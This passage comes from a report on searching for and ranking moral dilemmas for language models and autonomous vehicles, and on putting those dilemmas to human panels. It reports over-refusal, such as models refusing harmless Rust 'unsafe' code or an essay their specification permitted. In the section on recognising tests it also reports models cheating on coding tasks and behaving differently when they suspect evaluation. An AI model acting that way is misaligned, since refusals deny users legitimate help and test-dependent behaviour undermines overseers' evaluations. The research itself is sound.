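OpenAI had published a detailed model specification, so Zhang and colleagues could compare its models' answers with the specification's rules. Three judge models (Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the whole specification and rated each answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. An answer failed if at least two judges rated it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table gives the results for three random samples of 1,000 questions.

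| Questions sampled from | At least one OpenAI model failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|
| All generated questions | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

All five OpenAI models failed on 9.7 per cent of the questions with high disagreement among them, compared with 0.7 per cent of those with low disagreement. Looking for disagreement can therefore help find dilemmas, because a question on which five different answers all fail may have no compliant answer.

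The failures also cluster on particular questions. If every answer in the last row of the table had the same independent chance of failing, that chance would have to be about 29 per cent to give the 82.1 per cent figure. All five models would then fail together on only about 0.2 per cent of questions, but they actually did so on 5.1 per cent. Conflicts in the specification could explain this clustering, but so could habits that the five models share from their training.

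The team read some of these questions and found real conflicts, including one like the example at the start of this section. The specification called for models to assume the best of users, but it also restricted risky information without defining the risk in question. Another user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One model stressed fairness, while another stressed the market. The team judged that both broke the rule to keep an objective point of view, although it isn't clear what a neutral answer would have been.

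### What disagreement does and doesn't show

Most questions with high disagreement were not no-win situations, at least under OpenAI's specification. In the last row of the table, 94.9 per cent of questions received a passing answer from at least one model. If the judges are right, one passing answer shows that a good option exists, just as one successful run does in a driving simulator.

Models may disagree because some are mistaken. Several refused to help with "unsafe" code in the programming language Rust, where the word is an ordinary technical term, while smaller models correctly treated the request as harmless. Models can also give very different answers that are all acceptable. When a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the OpenAI models declined to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe.

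A search limited to questions on which models strongly disagree can miss problems that they share. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and the judges found that all had broken the specification. Models were supposed to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion, and the specification included a similar example in which the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company. It is debatable whether the vaccine question is a dilemma, since the tobacco example suggests that the specification already favoured writing the essay.

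The judges themselves often disagreed. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 68 to 77 per cent of answers, but they would often have agreed by chance. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

The judges agreed about 72 per cent of the time on average. They flagged about 40 per cent of answers overall, so chance alone would produce agreement on 52 per cent (0.4² + 0.6²). Kappa is therefore about 0.42, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

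When the team counted an answer as a failure if any one judge flagged it, the share of high-disagreement questions on which all five models failed rose from 9.7 to 49.4 per cent. The true number of conflicts is therefore very uncertain, though they clearly seem to be more common where models disagree. One judge, o3, also rated its own answers.

Zhang and colleagues found that the judges disagreed mostly because they interpreted the specification differently. In one example, a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted such a course because nothing in it was false, while another considered the omission inaccurate. If the accuracy rule explicitly covered omissions, the judges might agree without any public debate about values. Testers should therefore try to clarify the wording before presenting such a case as a dilemma.

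When all five models fail, testers also need to look for a sixth answer. They could tell a strong model which rules the first five answers broke and ask it to write one that follows them all. Zhang and colleagues did not report such a test. Their collection of questions has gaps because the models that wrote them often refused to cover serious biological and chemical risks.

### Filtering generated dilemmas

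Later studies have tried more selective ways to generate and filter conflicts. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, needed hard dilemmas to test whether models can predict their own decisions. They combined six moral conflicts, five kinds of relationship, five settings and five complications, and a model wrote one dilemma for each of the 750 combinations. Three judge models then estimated the probability that they would choose each of the two options. The team measured the spread with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

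$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} \mathrm{KL}(P_k \,\|\, M)$$

P_k is judge k's pair of probabilities, M is the average of the three pairs, and KL measures how far each judge's pair is from that average. The team kept the 196 of 750 dilemmas that scored above 0.2. If two judges give option A a 90 per cent chance and the third gives it 10 per cent, the score is about 0.33 (using natural logarithms), so the team would keep that dilemma.

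If all three judges give each option 50 per cent, the score is zero and the dilemma is discarded. Discarding it may suit an experiment on prediction, but it would be a mistake in a search for no-win situations, where an even split could be a sign of a hard case. The score also can't show that the options are bad, because judges might split the same way over two good restaurants.

Another way to filter scenarios is to have models judge the conflict directly. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) used several judge models to check whether the two sides of each scenario truly conflicted, whether both were about equally defensible, and whether the wording favoured one. Testers searching for no-win situations could also ask the judges whether each option would seriously harm somebody or break an important rule.

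Random pairs of values may barely conflict. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes its pairs from Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, which arranges ten basic human values in a circle, with opposed values, such as power and concern for everyone's welfare, on opposite sides. The researchers selected 12 opposed pairs and wrote 36 scenario templates, from which a model generated 1,440 questions. This method makes real conflicts more likely, but it limits the search to those 12 pairs.

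The ten tested models also ranked values differently in concrete conflicts than in an abstract questionnaire. Loyalty to tradition gained priority in all ten, and conformity lost priority in nine. Testers therefore can't predict how a model will handle a dilemma from its stated values alone.

### Agent dilemmas with a clear version for comparison

A model that can use tools may face a choice between acting and waiting. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, wrote three such dilemmas and then added context to each so that one option became clearly better.

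| Agent's dilemma | Context that favours acting | Context that favours not acting |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a chemical leak, or wait for legal review as instructed | A manager gives permission | Immediate action is no longer necessary |
| Recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already declined it as too expensive, or not | The person responsible for the customer asks for the upgrade | The sales instruction excludes vulnerable customers |
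| Answer a customer's question about data policy, or only give a link as the company prefers | The customer cites the law that allows disclosure | The internal documents contain errors, so only the link is reliable |

The added context gives everyone involved the same preference and removes any conflict with the agent's instructions, so one option now dominates the other, in the sense used earlier for driving. Testers can use such pairs to check their work, because a judge model that still rates the clear version as a dilemma is probably a poor judge of the original.

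Libert and colleagues tested nine models and found that some handled the clear versions badly. In the data-policy scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the better option in about 72 per cent of trials. It sometimes gave a direct answer even after the legal team had warned that the internal documents were wrong. A model's firm choice in the original dilemma may therefore reflect a habit rather than a judgment about that situation.

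The team also raised the stakes in five steps. In the sales scenario, the price of the upgrade rose from a small extra fee to half the customer's monthly pension, and the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it fell from 96 to 2 per cent. The upgrade may well help the customer at the lowest price and is plainly harmful at the highest, so the harder cases are probably in between.

Wording had a large effect. The researchers wrote five versions of each scenario, keeping every morally relevant fact and figure the same. For one model, the share of trials in which it took the action changed by 99 percentage points between versions. For eight of the nine models, the share changed by more than 50 points in at least one scenario.

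A measure of disagreement based on one wording is less reliable because two models that seem to disagree about values may only be reacting differently to a phrase. Before keeping a case, testers should run it several times in several wordings and check that the disagreement remains.

### The problem of third options

A car in an emergency has only a few possible manoeuvres, but a language model can usually refuse, ask a question, suggest a delay, help with part of a request or pass it to a person. A written dilemma can leave out these options even though the model may have them once it is deployed.

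Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, tested what happens when people see more than two options. They collected 307 dilemmas, 156 based on film plots and 151 about AI agents, each with two options. To each they added a compromise, which keeps an important aim from each side, and a reframed option, which brings in a new principle, another affected person, or a different time or institutional setting. Human writers produced the extra options for 164 dilemmas and GPT-5 for the other 143.

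Five people judged each dilemma. They chose one of the new options about 60 per cent of the time, whoever had written it. Two of the four options were new, so random choice would have given 50 per cent, and the preference is modest. Compromises alone received 35 to 38 per cent of choices, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. In the film-plot dilemmas about safety and security, people and models rarely chose either new option.

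The 15 language models in the study chose GPT-5's options 82 per cent of the time and the human-written ones 41 per cent. The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, which may explain some of the gap, but the models may also be more likely to choose text that resembles their own. Using only language models to decide whether a third option is good enough would be risky.

A popular option may also be impractical. When evaluators compared the reframed options in pairs, GPT-5's won 69 per cent of comparisons on how well they changed the terms of the conflict, but only 44 per cent on feasibility. Nobody carried out any of the options, so the study can't show whether they would work. Choi and colleagues do not claim that their alternatives resolve true moral dilemmas.

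Models also give different answers when they don't have to pick a side. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "Depends" or "Equal Preference" instead of choosing between two values or actions. Some versions of a small Mistral model gave one of these answers in nearly every concrete dilemma. A model may answer "Depends" to avoid the question, or because the scenario lacks a fact it needs. Testers should ask the model what its answer depends on, and add that fact to the scenario if it would have been available in real use.

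Deadlines, permissions and available tools can rule out alternatives in a text scenario, much as stopping distance does for a car. Libert and colleagues used time pressure and a single tool call to force a choice. Their chemical-leak agent needs a manager's approval to act, so a tester also has to consider whether the agent could call the manager. Suppose the leak will reach a nature reserve in 20 minutes and legal review will take two hours (both times are invented). The review would then finish too late to protect the reserve.

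| Option | A manager answers and approves within 5 minutes | No manager can answer in time |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the leak now | Breaks the approval rule | Breaks the approval rule |
| Wait for legal review | The leak reaches the reserve | The leak reaches the reserve |
| Call a manager first | The agent stops the leak with approval | The leak reaches the reserve |

The first situation is not no-win. The second may be, but only if the agent cannot do anything else useful, such as alert the emergency services. If managers are often unreachable, the company should arrange a backup before anyone debates what the agent should do.

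Testers can't list every possible reply, but they can ask people and several models to propose as many good ones as they can. The earlier score for rule conflicts could then measure the best of n replies:

$$\hat{B}_n(x) = \min_{a \in \{a_1,\ldots,a_n\}}\;\max_{r \in K}\; \frac{v_r(x,a)}{\tau_r}$$

The symbols mean the same as before, with replies in place of paths. A score of 1 or less means at least one reply is acceptable. If the judges score accurately, adding replies can lower the estimate but never raise it, so a score above 1 means only that nobody has found an acceptable reply yet.

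A long search for an acceptable reply could reject many true no-win situations, because judges sometimes accept bad replies. If a judge wrongly accepts 5 per cent of bad replies and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 20 bad replies is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A different judge, preferably a person with relevant expertise, should check any reply that passes.

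Testers should also check what happens after the proposed reply. If the reply is to ask the user a question, an auditing agent could play the user and answer it in several plausible ways. Asking is a good option if it usually leads to a safe result before the deadline, but not if the delay causes the harm. This proposed procedure combines existing methods, and none of the studies above has tested it as a whole.

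### Models that recognise a test

A written dilemma with two stark options and a contrived deadline may look like a test, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it studied distinguished internally between test prompts and prompts from ordinary use. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost never showing this ability to nearly matching American models within a few months.

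A model can look safer than it is if it recognises that it is being tested. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of hazardous tasks when it appeared from its reasoning to suspect a test, and in 39 per cent when it did not. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added a line to a coding task saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the result tentative, and it comes from a single task environment.

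*EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that recognising a test may also make a model behave worse, because it realises that its actions have no real consequences. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations, and found that all six did worse in the tests.

Hsu and Arnesen found that simply telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was false. This may partly explain why other findings conflict. In one *SayDo* task, the model suspected that it was in a simulated test and considered that refusing might be correct, but it guessed that it was expected to do the task and carried on.

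The purpose of a dilemma is especially easy to misread. One model may treat the chemical-leak scenario as a test of obedience and wait, while another treats it as a test of initiative and acts. They would appear to disagree about values when they had only interpreted the tester's purpose differently.

Looking for remarks about testing won't catch every case where testing affects a model's behaviour. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), what a model learns about tests in training may make it behave more safely even if it never mentions being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. Anthropic has instead looked for signs of test recognition inside its models. In *Anthropic should measure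 the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that the company linked these signs to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, but said little about how the choices changed.

Models are less likely to recognize a test when it is more realistic. An add-on for Petri runs the model with the instructions and surrounding software it has in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) simulated deployment of GPT-5.2 and found that three measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use.

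Realism can also change what a search finds. When Slater and colleagues gave the auditor a real codebase, cheating scores fell from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8 in the two pairings whose tests became noticeably more realistic. Some of the original cheating may have been a reaction to artificial tests, although the codebase may also have limited the situations the auditor could invent.

Testers can rely less on the model's behaviour by scoring the available replies themselves, since whether every reply is bad doesn't depend on which one the model chooses. They still need to see what the model chooses to learn how it would act without further guidance. They should place each shortlisted dilemma in a realistic deployment and repeat the test with different statements of its purpose. A choice that changes with the stated purpose is weak evidence of what the model would do for a real user.

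## How to choose which cases to put to people

A search can produce far more cases than people have time to discuss. A panel that meets for two six-hour days and spends 20 minutes on each case can cover 36. If the samples are typical, the previous section's search for value conflicts produced about 1,340 questions on which all five OpenAI models disagreed strongly and broke their specification, enough for 37 such panels. Testers can merge similar cases and drop those with an acceptable answer, but they will probably still have to choose among the rest.

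### Inventing situations for people to judge

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses the trolley problem to explain why the choice of cases matters. Suppose one person always wants to save more lives, and another would never divert a trolley towards anybody. They give the same answer if either track is empty or if the trolley is already heading for the smaller group. They disagree only when the larger group is on the current track and somebody is on the other. Only a question about this situation would show which of the two views a person holds, and one such question would be enough.

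ReQueST generates situations for a person to judge before anyone deploys the agent. A program first learns how the environment works from recordings of an agent acting at random. It then generates hypothetical sequences of behaviour, and the person labels each step good, neutral or unsafe. Four neural networks learn to predict these labels, and the program uses their predictions to generate the next sequences. When the person is satisfied with the predictions, the agent uses them to plan its actions.

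To compose a sequence τ, the program maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

Here J measures how useful the person's labels would be, p is the probability of the sequence under the learned model, and λ sets how much realism counts. Reddy and colleagues use four versions of J:

| Selection rule | Purpose | What it produced in a car-racing game |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain | Find labels likely to change the predictions | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
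| Highest predicted reward | Find bad behaviour that the networks rate as good | The car follows the road and takes a bend |
| Lowest predicted reward | Add examples of unsafe behaviour | The car leaves the road as quickly as possible |
| Most novel | Cover behaviour unlike anything labelled so far | The car stands still |

The uncertainty rule selects sequences on which the four networks disagree, so it can miss mistakes that they all make. The rule that selects the highest predicted reward can catch some of these. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. The early examples showed neutral positions at the lower left and good ones at the goal, further up and to the right. The networks wrongly predicted that positions beyond the goal would also be good. The highest-reward rule therefore selected the top right corner, and the answer corrected the mistake.

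Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on this navigation task, on the racing game and on recognising handwritten digits, with a program simulating the user. In the navigation task, ReQueST learned to recognise all the unsafe positions, and its agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods, in which the user was asked only about behaviour in the training environment, learned to recognise none of them, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time. But the experiment favoured ReQueST, because the agent started far from the trap in training and close to it in the test.

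In a fairer comparison, against imagined sequences chosen at random, ReQueST still learned faster in the digit and navigation tasks and did clearly better in the racing game. The most important rule varied by task. Dropping the uncertainty rule hurt performance on digits and navigation, while dropping the rule for the lowest predicted reward hurt most in the racing game.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated user with human contractors. They spent 160 hours exploring a three-dimensional world and 10 hours rating imagined clips of an agent collecting apples. The program chose the first 500 clips at random and the next 200 using only the rules for the highest and lowest predicted reward. With the walls removed from the edge of the world, this approach led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning.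 The agent collected two of the three apples on average, while the ordinary learner collected all three but fell more than 900 times in training.

Performance stopped improving after about 250 ratings, which is encouraging when human time is limited. But the contractors had a formula, which a panel discussing a dilemma doesn't have. Their instructions were to rate clips by the distance to the nearest apple and to give lower ratings for danger.

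Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, used simulations of moral choices to compare asking about the most informative pairs of cases with asking about random pairs. One of their examples is a choice between two kidney patients who would each gain 25 years of life. One has waited five years and has three elderly dependents, while the other has waited one year, has no elderly dependents and works longer hours. Informative pairs often helped when answers were fairly consistent and the program's model of the person was roughly right. They lost their advantage when the program modelled people's reasoning badly. When simulated people changed their views drastically and each case had many features, informative pairs did no better than random ones, and sometimes worse. Testers should therefore include some randomly chosen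 cases as a check.

### Ranking the cases a search has found

Testers who already have a collection of cases could rank them by likelihood, severity, disagreement, or how much a ruling would change the system's behaviour. For the last of these, a simple estimate is

$$E = n \times q$$

where n is how many situations a year the ruling would govern, and q is the chance that the panel would change what the system now does. The table uses invented figures for a fleet of cars. Its fourth column gives the share of people in a small pilot survey who wanted the car to act differently.

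| Case | Times a year (n) | Risk of serious injury with the best option | Wanted a change | Chance of a changed ruling (q) | Expected changes a year (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ambulance is stuck behind the car at a red light | 40,000 | 1% | 10% | 2% | 800 |
| A runaway lorry forces the car towards one of two groups | 20 | 80% | 35% | 20% | 4 |
| Two pedestrians step out at once from opposite sides | 200 | 25% | 50% | 50% | 100 |
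| A cyclist falls ahead while a motorcyclist follows closely | 5,000 | 15% | 85% | 95% | 4,750 |

Ranking the cases by likelihood puts the ambulance first, but the panel would probably just confirm what the car already does. Ranking by severity puts the lorry first, although a ruling would affect very few journeys. Ranking by how much people disagree puts the two pedestrians first. An even split suggests there is something to discuss, but it can also come from unclear wording, as with the language models in the previous section. This ranking puts the cyclist below the pedestrians and the lorry, because most people agree with one another about that case, even though they disagree with the car.

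Ranking cases by expected change (E) puts the cyclist first. This seems the best single guide to where a panel's time would make a difference, but testers have to guess the panel's answer to use it. It also gives a trivial change the same weight as one that saves a life, so testers should multiply E by the difference in harm when they can estimate that difference.

The result also depends on how widely a ruling applies. If the ruling on the two pedestrians settled 20,000 conflicts a year in which nobody had broken a rule, its expected effect would rise to 10,000 changes and it would rank first. Testers should therefore group cases by the conflict they pose before ranking them. None of the studies above compared these four rankings with real panels.

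Combining several criteria into one score requires weighting them. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) proposes that people define ethical measures before a military simulation and choose among a few options afterwards. A program would calculate the weights in between. In an invented example, one scenario scores 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality, and another scores 8 and 10. One of the paper's formulas gives weights of 0.54 and 0.46, so the first scenario ranks higher, by 9.94 to 8.92. Another formula gives weights of 0.07 and 0.93, so the second ranks higher, by 9.86 to 4.77.

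Akay and colleagues argue that a measure that hardly varies should get little weight. Under that rule, casualties would count for little if they were high in every scenario. This may make sense for telling scenarios apart, but it would be a poor way to decide which ones deserve a panel's attention.

### ASIMOV and the measurement of ethical difficulty

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, has funded work on generating military scenarios of increasing ethical difficulty. *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) invited proposals for a two-phase, 24-month programme in which contractors would measure how difficult a scenario is and how well an autonomous weapon behaves in it. The programme does not pay for the weapons or their software.

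Contractors must build generators that produce many versions of a scenario and make them progressively harder. The call for proposals lists ways to add difficulty, such as larger forces, weaker communications, enemy deception, changed rules of engagement and civilians close to a target. It sets a goal of scoring 80 per cent of scenarios accurately in the first phase and 95 per cent in the second. DARPA calls this coverage, but a benchmark could score every scenario it receives even if the generator left out the most important ones.

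DARPA (2024) named seven contractors: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. The university is working with Arizona State University on a project titled "Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems", according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*. T. J. Klausutis, the programme's manager, said DARPA did not know whether its aim was "even possible".

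*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Kitware and its partners, describes a detailed scoring method that rates each factor that makes a task harder on a scale up to 100. For a drone identifying vehicles, the paper's sample table lists rain, fog, altitude and time of day. The whole task's difficulty is the lowest of these ratings, so an agent can't earn a high score from a test that was hard in only one respect.

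This rule can give odd results. In the sample table, the thickest fog, the highest altitude and a time eight hours from solar noon each rate 100, while no rain rates 10. A flight in all of these conditions would therefore have a difficulty of 10. Much of this difficulty also comes from poor visibility rather than conflicting duties. Diller and colleagues describe finding an object in an open field on a clear day as the lowest of five levels of "ethical tension", and finding it among clutter in the rain as the highest. Engineers can deal with fog by improving the sensors or grounding the drone, so a panel is more useful when the drone can see clearly and still has no good option.

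In the experiment itself, Diller and colleagues generated 215 scenarios at 12 levels of difficulty by varying the drone's approach, how well its targets were concealed, and how many civilians were nearby and how close. The drone identified people and vehicles well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets near bystanders, even in easier scenarios, and the team concluded that it should not operate where civilians were likely to be present. This result is useful, but it reveals a fault in the drone and doesn't show that the drone lacked a good option.

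*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, comes closer to no-win situations. It covers the "soldier's dilemma", in which every choice leads to a poor outcome. In one example, a soldier faces a child soldier and may legally shoot in self-defence. DARPA funded the work, and the team included researchers from Lockheed Martin. They propose rating weapons with a number for legal compliance and optional letters for ethical abilities beyond it, including help with difficult choices. They assess the difficulty of a scenario before the simulation and the weapon's behaviour during it, but report no test results.

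The New Republic reports that DARPA's 2024 budget request allotted $5 million to ASIMOV, with $22 million to follow in 2025. Critics object to the program's aim and to who is doing the work. A philosopher from a rejected team complained that Raytheon, now part of RTX, was getting money to work out the ethics of weapons it would make. Another philosopher, Peter Asaro, said that ethics "isn't quantitative" and that people develop moral character by learning from their mistakes. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, replied that it would be useful to find out whether a computer can capture ethics.

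Asaro's objection is strongest against using a score to certify a weapon. A rough score could still help testers find cases for people to discuss, as long as nobody treats it as the answer. The objection about contractors applies to this use too. A company that chooses the scenarios can leave out the ones its product handles badly, so an independent group should be able to add cases.

### In the Moment and trusted decision-makers

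Another DARPA programme, In the Moment, deals with decisions that have no agreed right answer. It set out to compare algorithms with trusted human decision-makers (DARPA, 2022). Its manager, Matt Turek, explained that ordinary evaluation needs people to agree on the correct outcome, which they don't in difficult cases. The programme began with medical triage, where a medic decides whom to treat first.

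*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes triage scenarios built to bring out differences between decision-makers. Each scenario offers choices that reflect a high or low level of an attribute, such as willingness to take risks. *ALIGN* (2025) lists six attributes in the dataset: protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert and utilitarianism. In one of its examples, a thief has more serious injuries than the person who tried to stop the theft. A language model with no special instructions treats the thief first, but it treats the other person first when prompted to give moral desert more weight.

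Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* explains how the company's system matches a particular person. A language model rates how strongly each option reflects an attribute, and a formula selects the option whose rating is closest to that person's level. Suppose the person's level for moral desert is 0.9 and the two options are rated 0.2 and 0.7. The system picks the second because its rating is closer to 0.9.

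This approach selects cases much as ReQueST's trolley example does, because a case that every medic decides the same way can't show how they differ. It also shows a panel which value each option reflects. But matching a trusted medic's decisions doesn't show that the medic is right, and somebody still has to decide whether moral desert should affect treatment at all.

Kitware reports that its aligned systems beat baseline models and earned higher trust ratings in the first phase. The second phase, which began in April 2025, adds cybersecurity, and its goal is to raise a measure of delegation from 60 to 85 per cent. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes this measure as a preference for aligned systems over baseline ones, but its *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes it as the share of human decisions that people delegate to AI. People might prefer the aligned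 system and still not want either system to make the decision.

### The danger of showing people only extreme cases

Informative cases are not necessarily representative. When Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on digits and navigation under training conditions, it did no better than the simpler methods and sometimes did worse. Labels from ordinary behaviour were more useful for ordinary conditions. Keswani and colleagues also cite research showing that data chosen to suit one model may generalise poorly.

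A panel could have a similar problem. Suppose it sees only cases where swerving would lower the total risk of serious injury by 40 percentage points, and it adopts a rule to swerve whenever a pedestrian is in danger. Of 10,000 situations the rule covers, suppose 100 are like the panel's cases and swerving raises the risk by one percentage point in the other 9,900. The rule would prevent 40 serious injuries and cause 99, even though it worked in every case the panel discussed.

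The panel might avoid this by limiting the rule to cases where swerving greatly reduces the risk, but it is more likely to think of that limit after seeing some ordinary cases. Testers could reserve a third of the agenda for cases drawn at random from everyday driving or conversations, including some with easy answers. They should tell the panel how common each kind of case is and why it is on the agenda.

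If testers use the panel's answers to estimate how people would judge the system overall, they also need to correct for how they chose the cases. If they include every extreme case but only one in 500 ordinary ones, each ordinary case should count 500 times as much as each extreme one. With only 12 ordinary cases, the estimate would still be rough. Testers can get a better idea of a draft rule's effects by running it on several thousand randomly chosen scenes, and they can bring the worst results back to the panel before anyone adopts the rule.

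## How to ask for judgments and turn them into rules

In the case that ranked first in the previous section, a cyclist falls in front of the car while a motorcyclist follows closely behind. Before a panel rules on it, testers have to decide who should be on the panel, what its members will see, and whether to describe injuries as certain or as risks, because each of these decisions can change the ruling.

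### Whom to ask

Anyone who visited the Moral Machine website could take part. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) started with a representative sample of 4,104 Germans but kept only the 1,807 who correctly answered two control questions about the traffic situation. This removed answers based on a misunderstanding, but it may also have made the sample less representative.

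Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project let members of the public write and vote on principles for a language model. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 1,000 US adults submitted over 1,100 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2018) describes an older tool, GenEth, that relies on ethicists.

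A random sample can miss the people with the most at stake. If 3 per cent of adults rode motorcycles, a random panel of 40 would have a 30 per cent chance of including no motorcyclist. Testers could reserve places on the panel for people who would bear the risk under each option. If they also want to estimate public opinion, they could give those people's answers less weight in the total.

Organisers should also tell people how much power they have. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) distinguish consulting people, which leaves organisers free to ignore them, from giving them binding authority. They accept that either can be legitimate but want organisers to state which they are offering.

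### Text, video or a driving simulator

Most surveys use short texts or drawings. Behzadan, Minton and Munir (2018), in *TrolleyMod v1.0*, argue that such simple depictions may leave out details that matter to an ethical decision. Their program, built on the open-source driving simulator CARLA, puts a person in the driver's seat of a car that accelerates by itself towards victims on each side of the road. The person can only swerve left or right, and the designer can add invisible barriers to ensure the car hits somebody. The program records whom the car hits and starts the next scene.

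TrolleyMod gives people a realistic view of an artificial choice. A case found by search should keep the brakes and every other option that the real car would have. Testers could adapt TrolleyMod to show such cases, since its code is open. However, Behzadan and colleagues report no results from participants, so they have not shown that the extra realism changes anyone's answer.

Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, recorded the choices of 189 people who drove a car in virtual reality. Nearly all spared the larger group. When the choice was between one person and two, only 7 drove at the two. Most would also mount the pavement and hit one person there to save several in the road. In another scene they could drive off a cliff to save a group, and about half were willing to do so even for the smallest group.

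Some participants said afterwards that the car was too slow to kill anyone. One had driven into the group instead of off the cliff because he expected only injuries. The researchers had meant to ask about deaths, so he answered a different question. Researchers who use a simulator still need to tell people how likely each injury is.

A driver in a simulator also has little time to think, while the people who design a car's response have months. Quick reactions show what people do under pressure, which may differ from what they think a car should do. To ask what the car should do, testers could replay the scene and let people pause it and watch from different angles, with the estimated risks shown beside it.

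### Certain outcomes or risks

Krügel and Uhl asked about risk directly by showing people a self-driving car between two other road users and letting them place it in any of 99 positions. A crash was very unlikely, but the chance rose as the car moved closer to either road user, and the total chance was lowest in the middle. The car could not hit both road users, and any crash would kill everyone involved.

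On average, people moved the car closer to the vehicle with fewer passengers. The researchers' regression implies that they moved it about eight or nine positions farther when one vehicle held five passengers and the other held one than when both held the same number. The shift was similar when people imagined riding in the self-driving car, although leaving the middle raised their own chance of dying. In a follow-up, 50 of 57 people correctly identified the middle as the safer of two positions for the passenger, so most participants probably understood this risk.

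A simple model shows what such a sacrifice can achieve. Suppose the chance of hitting each neighbour changes exponentially with distance, and the car moves a distance x from the middle towards the emptier vehicle. If a crash on the fuller side would kill M people and one on the emptier side would kill F, the expected number of deaths is

$$D(x) = k\left(M e^{-bx} + F e^{bx}\right)$$

where k and b are constants. This is lowest at x = ln(M/F)/2b. With five people in one vehicle, one in the other and one in the self-driving car, M is 6 and F is 2. Moving from the middle to the best position then reduces expected deaths by 13 per cent and raises the passenger's own risk by 15 per cent.

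Earlier surveys, in which the outcomes were certain, found that people wanted to ride in cars that protected them no matter what happened to others. Krügel and Uhl suggest that people are more generous when they give up only a little safety. That is plausible, but half of Faulhaber and colleagues' participants accepted certain death in virtual reality, so the format of the question may matter as much as the certainty. Participants in both studies faced no real danger.

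A panel ruling on driving cases should see risks, because the car will have to act on risks. Many people find risks hard to understand, as Krügel and Uhl's control questions showed. A panel with time to ask questions could go over the figures before voting, so fewer people would have to be excluded.

### How wording changes the answer

Bigman and Gray asked people eight questions about what cars should do. In one, people could say that the car should kill children and save elderly people, kill elderly people and save children, or treat the two groups' lives equally. About 80 per cent chose equal treatment, whereas the Moral Machine had found a strong preference for saving the young.

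Awad, Dsouza and colleagues point out in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the word "kill" appears in the first two answers but not in the third. A car that treats everyone equally could also be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray's second study used wording between these two versions, and the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. A 27-point fall would turn a 70 per cent majority into a 43 per cent minority.

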